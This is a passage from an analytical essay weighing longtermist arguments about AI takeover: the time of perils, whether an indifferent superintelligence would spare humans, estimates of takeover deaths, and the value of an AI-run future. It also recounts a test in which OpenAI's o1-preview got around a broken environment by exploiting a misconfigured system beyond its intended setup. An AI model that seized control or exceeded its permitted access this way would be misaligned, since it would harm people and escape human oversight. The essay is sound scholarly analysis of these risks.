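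This third correction has a large gap for AI, because Thorstad leaves digital lives out of his demographic argument. He grants that digital populations built to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to use all the available room. A falling birth rate in South Korea is very little evidence of how they would grow. The first two corrections apply to digital minds as much as to anyone else, unless the risk falls.

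### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that existential risk will fall. Under the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, the risk is high now because people have gained dangerous technologies faster than they have learned to manage them. If humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk would drop and stay very low.

Let the risk be r for N centuries (N here is a length of time, as in Thorstad's notation) and a much lower rate s afterwards. Reaching the safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s, which is close to v/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

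f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the perils and can never exceed one century. The second part is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be huge. With r at 20 per cent and a 10 per cent cut, *High risk, low reward* gives these values, in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
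|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the period of peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent, the cut in risk is worth 16 centuries by the paper's formula, although its text gives 160. Without the later fall in risk, the same cut was worth a tenth of a century, so a short period of peril makes it 160 times more valuable even at that later risk. A long period of peril removes nearly all of the gain, because humanity is unlikely to reach the end of it whatever anyone does now.

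If the period of peril is short, the ordinary view that greater dangers deserve more attention also holds again. The second part of the formula contains r × (1 − r)^(N − 1), which is largest when r equals 1/N. If the perils last two centuries, a 10 per cent cut in the risk is therefore worth more when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 1 per cent, and its value rises until the risk reaches 50 per cent.

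The fall in risk has to be extraordinary, though. For humanity to last ten million centuries on average, as Bostrom's 10^16 requires, the later risk must be about one in ten million per century. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a large fall and finds all of them too weak:

- *Wisdom.* Humanity may become more prudent and united. But some countries already contain over 5 per cent of the world's people, so acting for everyone would multiply the number whose safety they consider by at most twenty.
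- *Wealth.* Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that under some conditions this drives risk towards zero. In his model consumption causes the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it.
- *Space.* Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes. But the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken over the Earth.

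### Would aligned superintelligence end the perils?

The best-known route to safety is AI itself. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might give a single agency control of civilisation and the ability to manage every existential risk. If that agency were aligned, it could watch for engineered diseases and prevent anyone from building an unaligned rival. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside as too large a topic for one paper, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, limits his negative conclusion to arguments that don't appeal to AI. His criticism is therefore weakest against the version of the argument that people in AI safety most often have in mind.

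Thorstad's general conditions still apply. Ending the perils means removing nearly all existential risks, including those from new inventions, and keeping them away permanently. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, accepts both conditions but argues that superintelligence differs from a danger that recurs every century, because people face the transition to it only once. Either superintelligence is impossible or people will build it. If it is impossible, or if they build it and survive the transition, this particular threat is over.

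That answer is convincing if the first aligned superintelligence gains lasting control over all the others. If companies and governments keep building stronger systems, the risk recurs with each new generation, much as it does in Thorstad's simple model. So the answer works only if there is something close to a single dominant power. Like a strong world government, such a power could make people safer but their future worse.

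*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives rough estimates for a related idea. It models a perilous period that humanity can leave through extinction or through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy dramatically. The estimates come from a 2022 forecasting tournament with questions reaching to 2100. The answers of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, imply a 3.65 per cent chance of leaving the period, including 2.75 percentage points from transformative AI. The answers of experts in the relevant fields imply a 30.1 per cent chance, including 25 points from transformative AI. Forecasts about AI from 2022 are now old. The model also treats extinction and transformative AI as mutually exclusive, so it leaves out the possibility that transformative AI arrives and then kills everyone.

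A defender of the large numbers doesn't have to be confident that AI will end the perils. Newberry pointed out before Thorstad's papers appeared that a high near-term risk can at most reduce humanity's expected lifespan on Earth from a million years to nothing, whereas lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. Suppose someone sees a 1 per cent chance that risk will be 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then fall to one in ten million, and a 99 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent for ever. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, or about 1,600 centuries on average. If the chance of lasting safety were only one in a million, that possibility would still contribute 0.16 of a century, more than the tenth of a century that the cut is worth in Thorstad's simple model.

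## Estimate what an indifferent superintelligence would take

An AI takeover could kill the eight billion people now alive, and it could take away humanity's control of everything beyond the Earth, where nearly all the people in the largest estimates of future population would live. An AI could take control of space and leave the people on Earth alive, so the two losses need separate estimates.

### Why indifference could kill

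Soares sets out the basic case in *But why would the AI kill us*. He asks what would happen to people under an AI that truly didn't care about them, or about any other sentient life. His answer comes down to four steps:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
2. People use matter and energy, and their survival depends on much more than they use. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere"), the Earth would freeze, even if the AI never touched anyone.
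3. People might interfere. They may be no match for a superintelligence themselves, but they have just built one and could build another.
4. Nothing in the AI's goals counts against removing them.

A common reply is that space holds far more resources than the Earth, so the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could use both, as long as the Earth provides more energy than extraction uses. In a comment under the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people might die. But he thinks the Dyson sphere Soares stresses matters much less than the by-products of very fast industrial growth, which could wreck the Earth's climate early on.

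Step 1 assumes that the AI keeps wanting more. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky considers an easygoing AI that takes a few gigawatts and stops. He first argues that a company whose AI left to run on a single solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy, and that an AI with a hundred jumbled goals would want all of the Sun's energy if even one of those goals had no natural limit.

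Yudkowsky cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model as evidence that training produces persistence. The model had to break into a computer and retrieve a secret text, but the computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, launched a fresh copy of the target and had it print out the text. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes a system persistent at its assigned task, but wanting all the Sun's energy goes far beyond that.

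*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that even an AI with a use for people would be unlikely to keep them happy and free, because doing so is hardly ever the most efficient way to get anything else. For example, an AI might prize symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but their atoms could form something more symmetrical. Even if the AI liked exactly the human kind of symmetry, it would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs similarly bred hens that lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same problem arises for an AI that values truth or beauty.

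### What it would cost to leave people alone

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of 150 billion metres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts to keep their bodies running. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take a good deal more.

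The Earth is negligible on a cosmic scale. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, taken from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. This is half the number Newberry used. If each galaxy has 10^11 stars, the Earth receives about one part in 10^30 of the light from all those stars.

An AI that spared the Earth would lose far more to delay than to forgone sunlight. The expansion of the universe steadily carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later gets fewer of them. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI by about a month, at a loss of between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks the delay would probably be under a month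 and the loss well under a billionth. Sheltering people while the oceans boiled would take fewer resources than saving the Earth, and keeping only digital copies of their brains would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth.

These fractions are tiny, but a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, which is a lot for an AI to give up if it has no reason at all to spare people.

### Whether a cheap favour is likely

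Yudkowsky makes this point with Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of 170 billion dollars. Taking 77 dollars from that fortune is like taking Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on a stranger's project, but he would have to want to, and his wealth does not make that likely. Even if he spent all his money on random 77-dollar projects, he would run out before funding three billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that.

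Christiano agrees that a motive is necessary but thinks a tiny one would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and humans are the civilisation that made it, so he finds it hard to be confident that it would not care about them even slightly. But if the stakes for the AI are so low, a slight preference for people to be dead would also be enough to decide what it does.

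Much of this dispute is about the word "indifferent". Soares says repeatedly that his essay concerns an AI that is *utterly* indifferent. An AI that gave human welfare a trillionth of its concern would not be indifferent in that sense, though it would still be unaligned. The substantive disagreement is over how likely an unaligned AI is to have even that much concern, and of the right kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the companion to their book, they distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only fragments of them. The first might set aside a small, pleasant corner of the universe. They would expect imperfect training to produce the second, and fragments of human values need not lead to anything pleasant. An AI that liked humans might still alter them, just as people who love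 nature might remove its parasites if they could.

They add that even a wish for "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for everyone to die. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

This is a stronger argument that humans would not live well than that they would not survive, since people are still alive in several of the examples. But both sides define "death" broadly. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI rewires them against their will into very different people, and Soares doesn't count a facsimile of humanity as survival. So some of the companion's worst cases are deaths by Greenblatt's definition, and his view and the companion's differ mainly on probability.

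A superintelligence that doesn't care about people might still spare them in order to trade with them. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

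But the law shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than seizing the other country's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. For people to be worth the sunlight they use, they would have to turn it into something the AI valued more than anything it could make from the same light, which seems unlikely.

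Greenblatt suggests that the AI may later meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. He also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Either could give even a strictly indifferent AI a reason to keep humans alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he calls one version of the acausal idea "mumbojumbo". His main reply is that people who ask why an AI would kill them are not usually hoping to be kept in an alien zoo.

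### How many people would die

Christiano estimates about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. If a takeover happens, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He describes his breakdown as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

For industrial growth, he starts from an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, might be racing other AIs that would overtake it if it slowed down, or might never get round to such a minor task. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from this cause. He raises this to 75 per cent because the AI might have a much stronger motive,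 or might not want to grow fast.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

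The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

The third row has little to do with indifference after victory. A weak AI may kill people because it can't otherwise be sure of winning, and failed takeover attempts may kill many before one succeeds. But an AI that needs human allies for a while has a reason to kill fewer. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose a war. He considers death through pure indifference possible but less likely than death from such conflict, from a weak AI's struggle for power, or from an AI whose preferences conflict with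 human survival.

Greenblatt's total depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance he gives that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. He lists reasons for that figure but gives no detailed argument. One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the argument's structure but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That reader thought that if training had made an AI care about humans for their own sake, the training would probably have gone well enough to prevent a takeover. Replacing 85 per cent with 12 lowers the chance of being spared for this reason from about 70 per cent to about 10. No experiment has measured how much a superintelligence would care about people, so both people's estimates are largely guesses.

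They matter a great deal to anyone who counts only people alive today. If half of humanity dies in a takeover, the hypothetical billion-dollar programme prevents 40,000 deaths in expectation, not 80,000. The same money would save 200,000 lives now, so the programme would have to lower the chance of a takeover by one in 20,000 to match that.

Greenblatt and Christiano nonetheless say that their concern about AI depends little on the exact figure. Another commenter on Soares's essay objects that the figure matters to the public, because most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies. The commenter argues that a campaigner who cares mainly about the galaxies should therefore be especially careful not to exaggerate the deaths. Soares denies that he is misleading anyone, and doubts that people would care so little about the far future if they reflected.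 Still, it seems fair to expect this care from anyone who makes the argument.

### Alive but not in control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that survival without control is a likely outcome of the present course of AI development. People would live, perhaps very well, on a tiny share of the universe's resources. On this view, the usual comparison with farm animals fails because they suffer when people extract something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans. If it kept them at all, it would have no reason to keep them badly, and good conditions would take few extra resources. According to the essay, this outcome does require some slight concern for humanity, which training on human writing might plausibly produce.

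The range of concern that would keep people alive but leave them with little power may be wider than one reader suggests. That reader calls the balance fragile because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less and would have a real share of power if it valued them a little more. On Greenblatt's figures, though, less than a billionth of the AI's concern could be enough to keep people alive, while a thousandth would still leave them with almost nothing to decide.

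For people alive today, such a future could resemble *Earthbound*, the outcome in which humans live well but never leave their planet. On a person-affecting view, there might be little to regret in it. It might also largely satisfy Frick's concern for the survival of humanity, depending on how much of human life the AI left people free to run. But humans would be like the giant pandas in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which survive because another species has chosen to conserve them. The essay points out that limited matter would also limit how far people could develop and how long their civilisation could last after the stars burned out.

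On the total view, people's survival hardly changes how much humanity loses. Suppose the AI leaves people the Earth for as long as it stays habitable, which allows Bostrom's 10^16 lives. That is far more than the eight billion people now alive, but only one part in 10^38 of the largest estimate from Newberry's figures. Even if the AI gave humanity four galaxies, it would keep 99.9999999 per cent of the reachable galaxies for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy. Whether they are right depends almost entirely on what the AI does with everything outside the terrarium.

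## Estimate what a future run by such an AI is worth

A, the value of the AI-run future in the formula, depends largely on what the AI would do with everything outside the Earth. The closer A is to H, the value of the human-run future, the less would be lost in a takeover beyond the lives of people alive now. Nobody has observed a civilisation run by an AI, so most of the evidence comes from thought experiments and guesses about how training shapes an AI's goals.

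### The case for almost nothing

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the strongest claim, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He thinks those goals must also inherit "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He would welcome even a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if something works to bring it about.

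A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it forever. Another might want all the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they corresponded to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible. Bostrom made the same worry famous as "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation full of technical marvels in which nobody is conscious.

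Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is a quirk of evolution, so a superintelligence need not find endless repetition pointless. He expects most AIs to explore for as long as new information helps them reach their goals, and then to repeat the best option they have found. One critic answers that most advanced minds should be curious and in touch with reality, because new information and accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. That seems right about the early stages, but an AI that has found the best possible paperclip factory has no use for further experiments, and nearly all of the future could come after that point.

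The cases of repetition and false feelings are a problem for people who also stress how large the future could be. The largest estimates of N come from adding up lives, each as valuable as the last. On a simple version of the total view, where pleasure is what counts and it adds up, only the missing consciousness ruins the future. A superb experience replayed 10^30 times is worth 10^30 superb experiences, so the mind without boredom has made an excellent future. Anyone who calls that future worthless has to say that repeats add little or nothing, and it is then fair to ask how many of 10^54 human lives would be near repeats of one another.

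Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* also suggests a less demanding standard. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, people might want to be friends with it. An unaligned AI with those three qualities might therefore produce something worthwhile even if it missed most of the detail of human values.

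### A theorem about goals that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that looks like mathematical support for fragility. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Raising any attribute uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum. An AI pursues a goal that includes some of these attributes but omits at least one.

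If such an AI settles into a final state, every attribute its goal omits will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could still score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources for something the goal mentions, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. It starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. It may pass through 5 for each on its way, which would raise the total to 20. But it ends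 with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

But 14.1 is still 71 per cent of the best possible total, even though the system ignored half of what its designers cared about. The theorem gets a much worse result by letting the floors drop. A simpler case from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, helps to show why this matters. Let x be happiness and y beauty, let value be x + y, and let the resource limit be 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible total is about 6.64, with happiness and beauty at 3.32 each. An AI that maximises only happiness ends up here instead:

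| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Neth's own case has a floor of 0, and the other two rows extend it. With that floor, the AI makes things worse if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but slightly better if both start at 2. If beauty can fall to −100, the AI destroys 100 units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

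The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises the lower rows. For any level of value, however low, the AI will end up at or below it if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem requires compactness, which loosely means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result must be either beyond the available resources or worse than the chosen level. Neth points out that no measure of value with a lowest possible score can meet this condition, although a badly chosen goal can still do harm when value has a lower limit.

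Neth instead assumes that some attribute omitted from the AI's objective is now above its minimum. He also assumes that any world achievable with the available resources would be worse than the present one if that attribute were at its minimum. It follows that the AI eventually makes the world worse than it is now. These assumptions are reasonable for a university department that counts papers and ignores their significance, but together they are very strong for the reachable universe, where they could mean that a billion galaxies of happy lives without beauty are worse than the Earth today.

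How the attributes combine determines whether omitting one loses part of the future's value or all of it. The recommendation example adds them. If it multiplied them, the best result would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, and the AI's result would be zero. Consciousness may well work like a multiplier, since a beautiful world that nobody experiences may have no value. It's much harder to believe that every human value on the list works this way.

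Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in their model, people can gain from an AI with an incomplete goal if they keep correcting the goal or if the AI leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. A locked-in takeover would end all correction, and an indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to leave anything unchanged.

### Replacement and the size of the gap

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objects that the argument about lost future value fits asteroids much better than AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but he denies that it is automatically as bad as the loss of 10^23 future lives, a figure he takes from Bostrom.

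Even if AIs do replace humans, it doesn't follow that only the eight billion deaths are at stake. As one commenter replied, that would be true only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in value:

8 × 10^9 / 10^23 = 8 × 10^−14

On the total view, if the AI-run future fell short of the human-run one by more than eight parts in 100 trillion of the best feasible future's value, the shortfall would outweigh all present deaths combined. This threshold depends on N, the number of future lives. It is about 10^−44 with the 10^54 lives from Newberry's figures, and 2 with the 4 × 10^9 lives that Thorstad's model gives for the Earth at a 20 per cent risk per century. With a threshold of 2, even the whole difference in value between the best future and an empty one would matter less than the deaths.

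A could also be higher than H. Barnett has argued that nobody has good evidence on whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so impartial people should suspend judgement. If someone thought a gain and an equal loss were exactly as likely, the expected gap would be zero and only the deaths would count. But that result requires the two probabilities to match to about thirteen decimal places, and nobody has grounds for so precise a belief. A tiny lean in either direction would be just as hard to justify, and a poor reason to spend a billion dollars. The argument therefore needs a substantial reason to think that A is lower than H.

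In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that people who would welcome any alien civilisation are imagining ones that already contain conscious beings, enjoyment and variety. He says they don't picture a universe of paperclips because their own values limit what they imagine, without their noticing. This is a good reply to somebody who would welcome anything, but Barnett claims only that the AIs people actually build are likely to have some of these good things, and he has examined two reasons for doubting it.

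### Whether the AIs would be conscious

Barnett sees little reason to think that unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious. Leading theories of consciousness, such as global workspace theory, explain it by how a system processes information, and computers could do the same kind of processing. Many people think that humans and octopuses are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may not be especially rare. An odd goal doesn't rule out consciousness either. A person who wants a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from it, though that desire is hardly nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

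The octopus comparison is weak evidence about computers, since octopuses and humans are both animals with nervous systems. But Barnett only needs to compare unaligned AIs with aligned ones. Two systems with the same design and nearly the same training are probably either both conscious or both not, even if only one has the goals its makers intended.

A difference could appear later if people found out what consciousness requires, because they could then make sure that the minds they created had it. An indifferent AI that designed thousands of generations of successors would keep consciousness only where it was useful. Barnett expects efficiency to determine whether AIs are conscious in a human-run economy too, because most people would care about the goods and services that AIs produced, not about what producing them was like. None of this matters to someone who thinks that satisfying preferences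 is valuable even if nobody is conscious.

### Whether they would want to create good lives

The other reason for doubt is that humans might deliberately fill the universe with good lives, whereas unaligned AIs would not. Barnett is sceptical of this too, mainly because of how humans behave. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, they usually bring conscious creatures into existence for food. Many want to leave nature as it is, even where a utilitarian would rather build on it. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts and might be more utilitarian than people.

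Barnett expects future minds to appear mainly as a by-product of ordinary production. Greenblatt disagrees and expects most of them to exist for other reasons. He also thinks that people who reflect a great deal will tend to become more altruistic.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose humans spend 1 per cent of their resources on creating as many good lives as possible and 99 per cent on themselves, and that spending on themselves creates good lives only by accident, at a ten-thousandth of the rate per unit of resources. The 1 per cent then produces about 100 times as many good lives as the other 99 per cent. An AI with the same resources but no interest in good lives would produce only the accidental ones, so its future would be worth about 1 per cent of the human one. Even if Barnett is right that few people are utilitarians, those few could therefore account for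 most of H.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that spent 1 per cent of its resources on creating good lives would create about as much value as the humans. An AI indifferent to humans could still care about other minds, including its own copies. The argument that the future would be worthless is strongest for an AI that cares about no minds at all, like the one in Soares's essay.

Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Some people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do, much as parents are happy for their children. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good. He doesn't trust either comparison, but he thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than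 its experiences, because its preferences decide what happens to everything else. He expects that an AI whose goals don't include valuable experience would produce too little of it by accident to make much difference.

He also described a case in which handing over control might be reasonable. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody would have chosen its goals, so it would be unaligned. But people could first test whether it was kind, and in particular whether it would hand over control to another civilisation if their positions were reversed. Christiano called the strategy implausible, but the example shows that an unaligned mind can have good values. This is one reason he thought the question of which AIs would be good successors deserved far more work.

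Greenblatt and Barnett gave similar estimates in an earlier exchange. Greenblatt thought an unaligned AI that took over might capture 10 to 30 per cent of the value of the future. Barnett valued aligned AI built the next day at 100 per cent and unaligned AI built the next day at 15 per cent. He said he had not thought much about the exact figures, and they partly reflect his attachment to the people and communities that exist now, so his 15 per cent isn't purely a total-view estimate. On both men's figures, a takeover would lose at least 70 per cent of the value, which is far more than eight parts in 100 trillion.

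### Which humans the AI should be compared with

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do it. He expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers choose what to reward in an AI and can watch its behaviour far more closely than a society can watch its members.

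But an AI or human who takes over is unlikely to be typical. Suppose kindness scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60 for humans and from 20 to 90 for AIs. The average AI is kinder, at 55 against 50. If only those scoring below 45 would seize power, the humans who did so would average 42.5 and the AIs 32.5. The AIs who seized power would be less kind because AI values are much more uncertain.

Davidson accepts that this selection effect counts against the AI, but he thinks it is not decisive. He argues that whether an AI seizes power may depend mostly on whether it accepts human control, and training could fail to make it do so while still giving it fairly good goals. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A superintelligence should also make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in handling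 threats. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Much of this depends on training that rewards AIs for being helpful, honest and harmless, but Davidson expects future systems to learn more of their behaviour from automated tasks that reward success. That could teach them to care about making progress and avoiding unnecessary work, and an AI with such drives might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. He still expects some decent values to survive, but this part of his case is much more speculative than his observations about human tyrants.

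His comparison matters for the formula because H includes futures in which a dictator takes over. A safety programme that worked only by making AI obey whoever controlled it could turn some AI takeovers into human ones, which on Davidson's view could be a loss.

Carlsmith has raised a more general problem for fragility by asking why it wouldn't apply to human successors too. People's values differ, and they might differ much more after centuries of new technology and reflection. If a small error in values ruins a future once somebody pursues those values with enormous power, then a future run by other humans might be nearly worthless by one's own standards. H would then be close to 0 as well, and a safety programme would have little to save. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly doubt that human preferences are the right target for alignment, since humans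 include sociopaths and sadists.

Yudkowsky could reply that people share most of their psychology, so their values are much closer to one another's than to an AI's. But then the argument works only if value is fragile enough for the differences between people and AIs to ruin the future, but not so fragile that the differences among people would ruin it too. This is believable for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It is harder to be confident about an AI that learned its concepts from human writing, though such an AI could know what people value without valuing it itself.

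### Futures worse than nothing

A can also be negative. A reply to Christiano's essay described how an indifferent AI might cause vast suffering without wanting to. It could need huge numbers of worker programs, and the most efficient way to make them effective might also make them feel pain. Pain seems to have evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, so it may be a simple way to guide the behaviour of other agents too. Humans also evolved empathy, but an AI that ruled alone might not need it.

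How likely this is depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care would probably create a great many that do. If suffering depends on having a particular kind of self-model, fewer programs would suffer. Nobody knows which is true. Doubt about whether AIs would be conscious also applies here, so people who dismiss the pleasures of future AIs because they think machines can't be conscious should dismiss their pains too.

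A small chance of a terrible future can cancel out a larger chance of a good one. Suppose the AI-run future has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 15 per cent chance of being worth 0.2 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −1. The average is 0.03 − 0.05, or −0.02. If H is 0.5, the gap between the two futures is 0.52, only slightly more than the 0.5 it would be if the AI-run future were worth 0. The chance of a terrible future could matter far more on suffering-focused views, where the worst outcomes might be much further below zero than the best are above it.

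A human-run future could contain suffering workers too. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral concern, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AIs. Some of the risk of suffering therefore belongs in H, and preventing a takeover removes only the part specific to A.

An AI-run future with no feeling in it might also be worse than an empty one. If other civilisations exist within reach, or will arise there, an expanding AI could take the space and energy they would have used. A nuclear war that ended humanity would leave those resources for them. One of Christiano's commenters concluded that an expanding AI with no moral value of its own would be much worse than such a war.

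### What each position implies

The claim that "all future value" would be lost is probably too strong for unaligned AI in general. It is more reasonable for an AI that cared about no minds at all, since good lives would then exist only by accident and bad ones could exist just as easily. For an AI with a distorted version of human values, any estimate from slightly below 0 to a sizeable fraction of H seems defensible. Experiments on present systems can't settle which kind of AI would take over, although some evidence could shift the estimates.

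| Position | Value of the AI-run future | Evidence that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing one key part of human values ruins the rest (*Value is Fragile*) | About 0 | AIs with imperfectly copied values that still make choices people endorse on reflection, even when nobody can correct them |
| Nobody in it is conscious (Bostrom's Disneyland) | 0 | A well-supported theory of consciousness that covers computers |
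| Values add up, and the AI's goal omits some of them | 0.64 and 0.71 in the two worked cases with floors at zero; lower if the goal includes less | Reasons to think that the missing values multiply the others, or that they can fall far below zero |
| An unaligned AI keeps part of the value (Greenblatt) | 0.1 to 0.3 of what an aligned future would be worth | How much people would spend on creating good lives after long reflection, and whether AIs trained like today's would do the same |
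| AIs replace humans, and nobody can say which would do better (Barnett) | Possibly close to H, above or below it; his own earlier figure was 0.15 of an aligned future | Evidence about the goals that training actually produces |
| A human dictator could be worse than an AI (Forethought) | Plausibly above a dictator's future; no number given | Signs that training on automated tasks weakens kindness and honesty |
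| The AI's workers suffer in vast numbers | Below 0 | Whether simple programs can suffer, and whether pain-free designs work as well |

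## Estimate what the human-run future is worth, and whether the difference lasts

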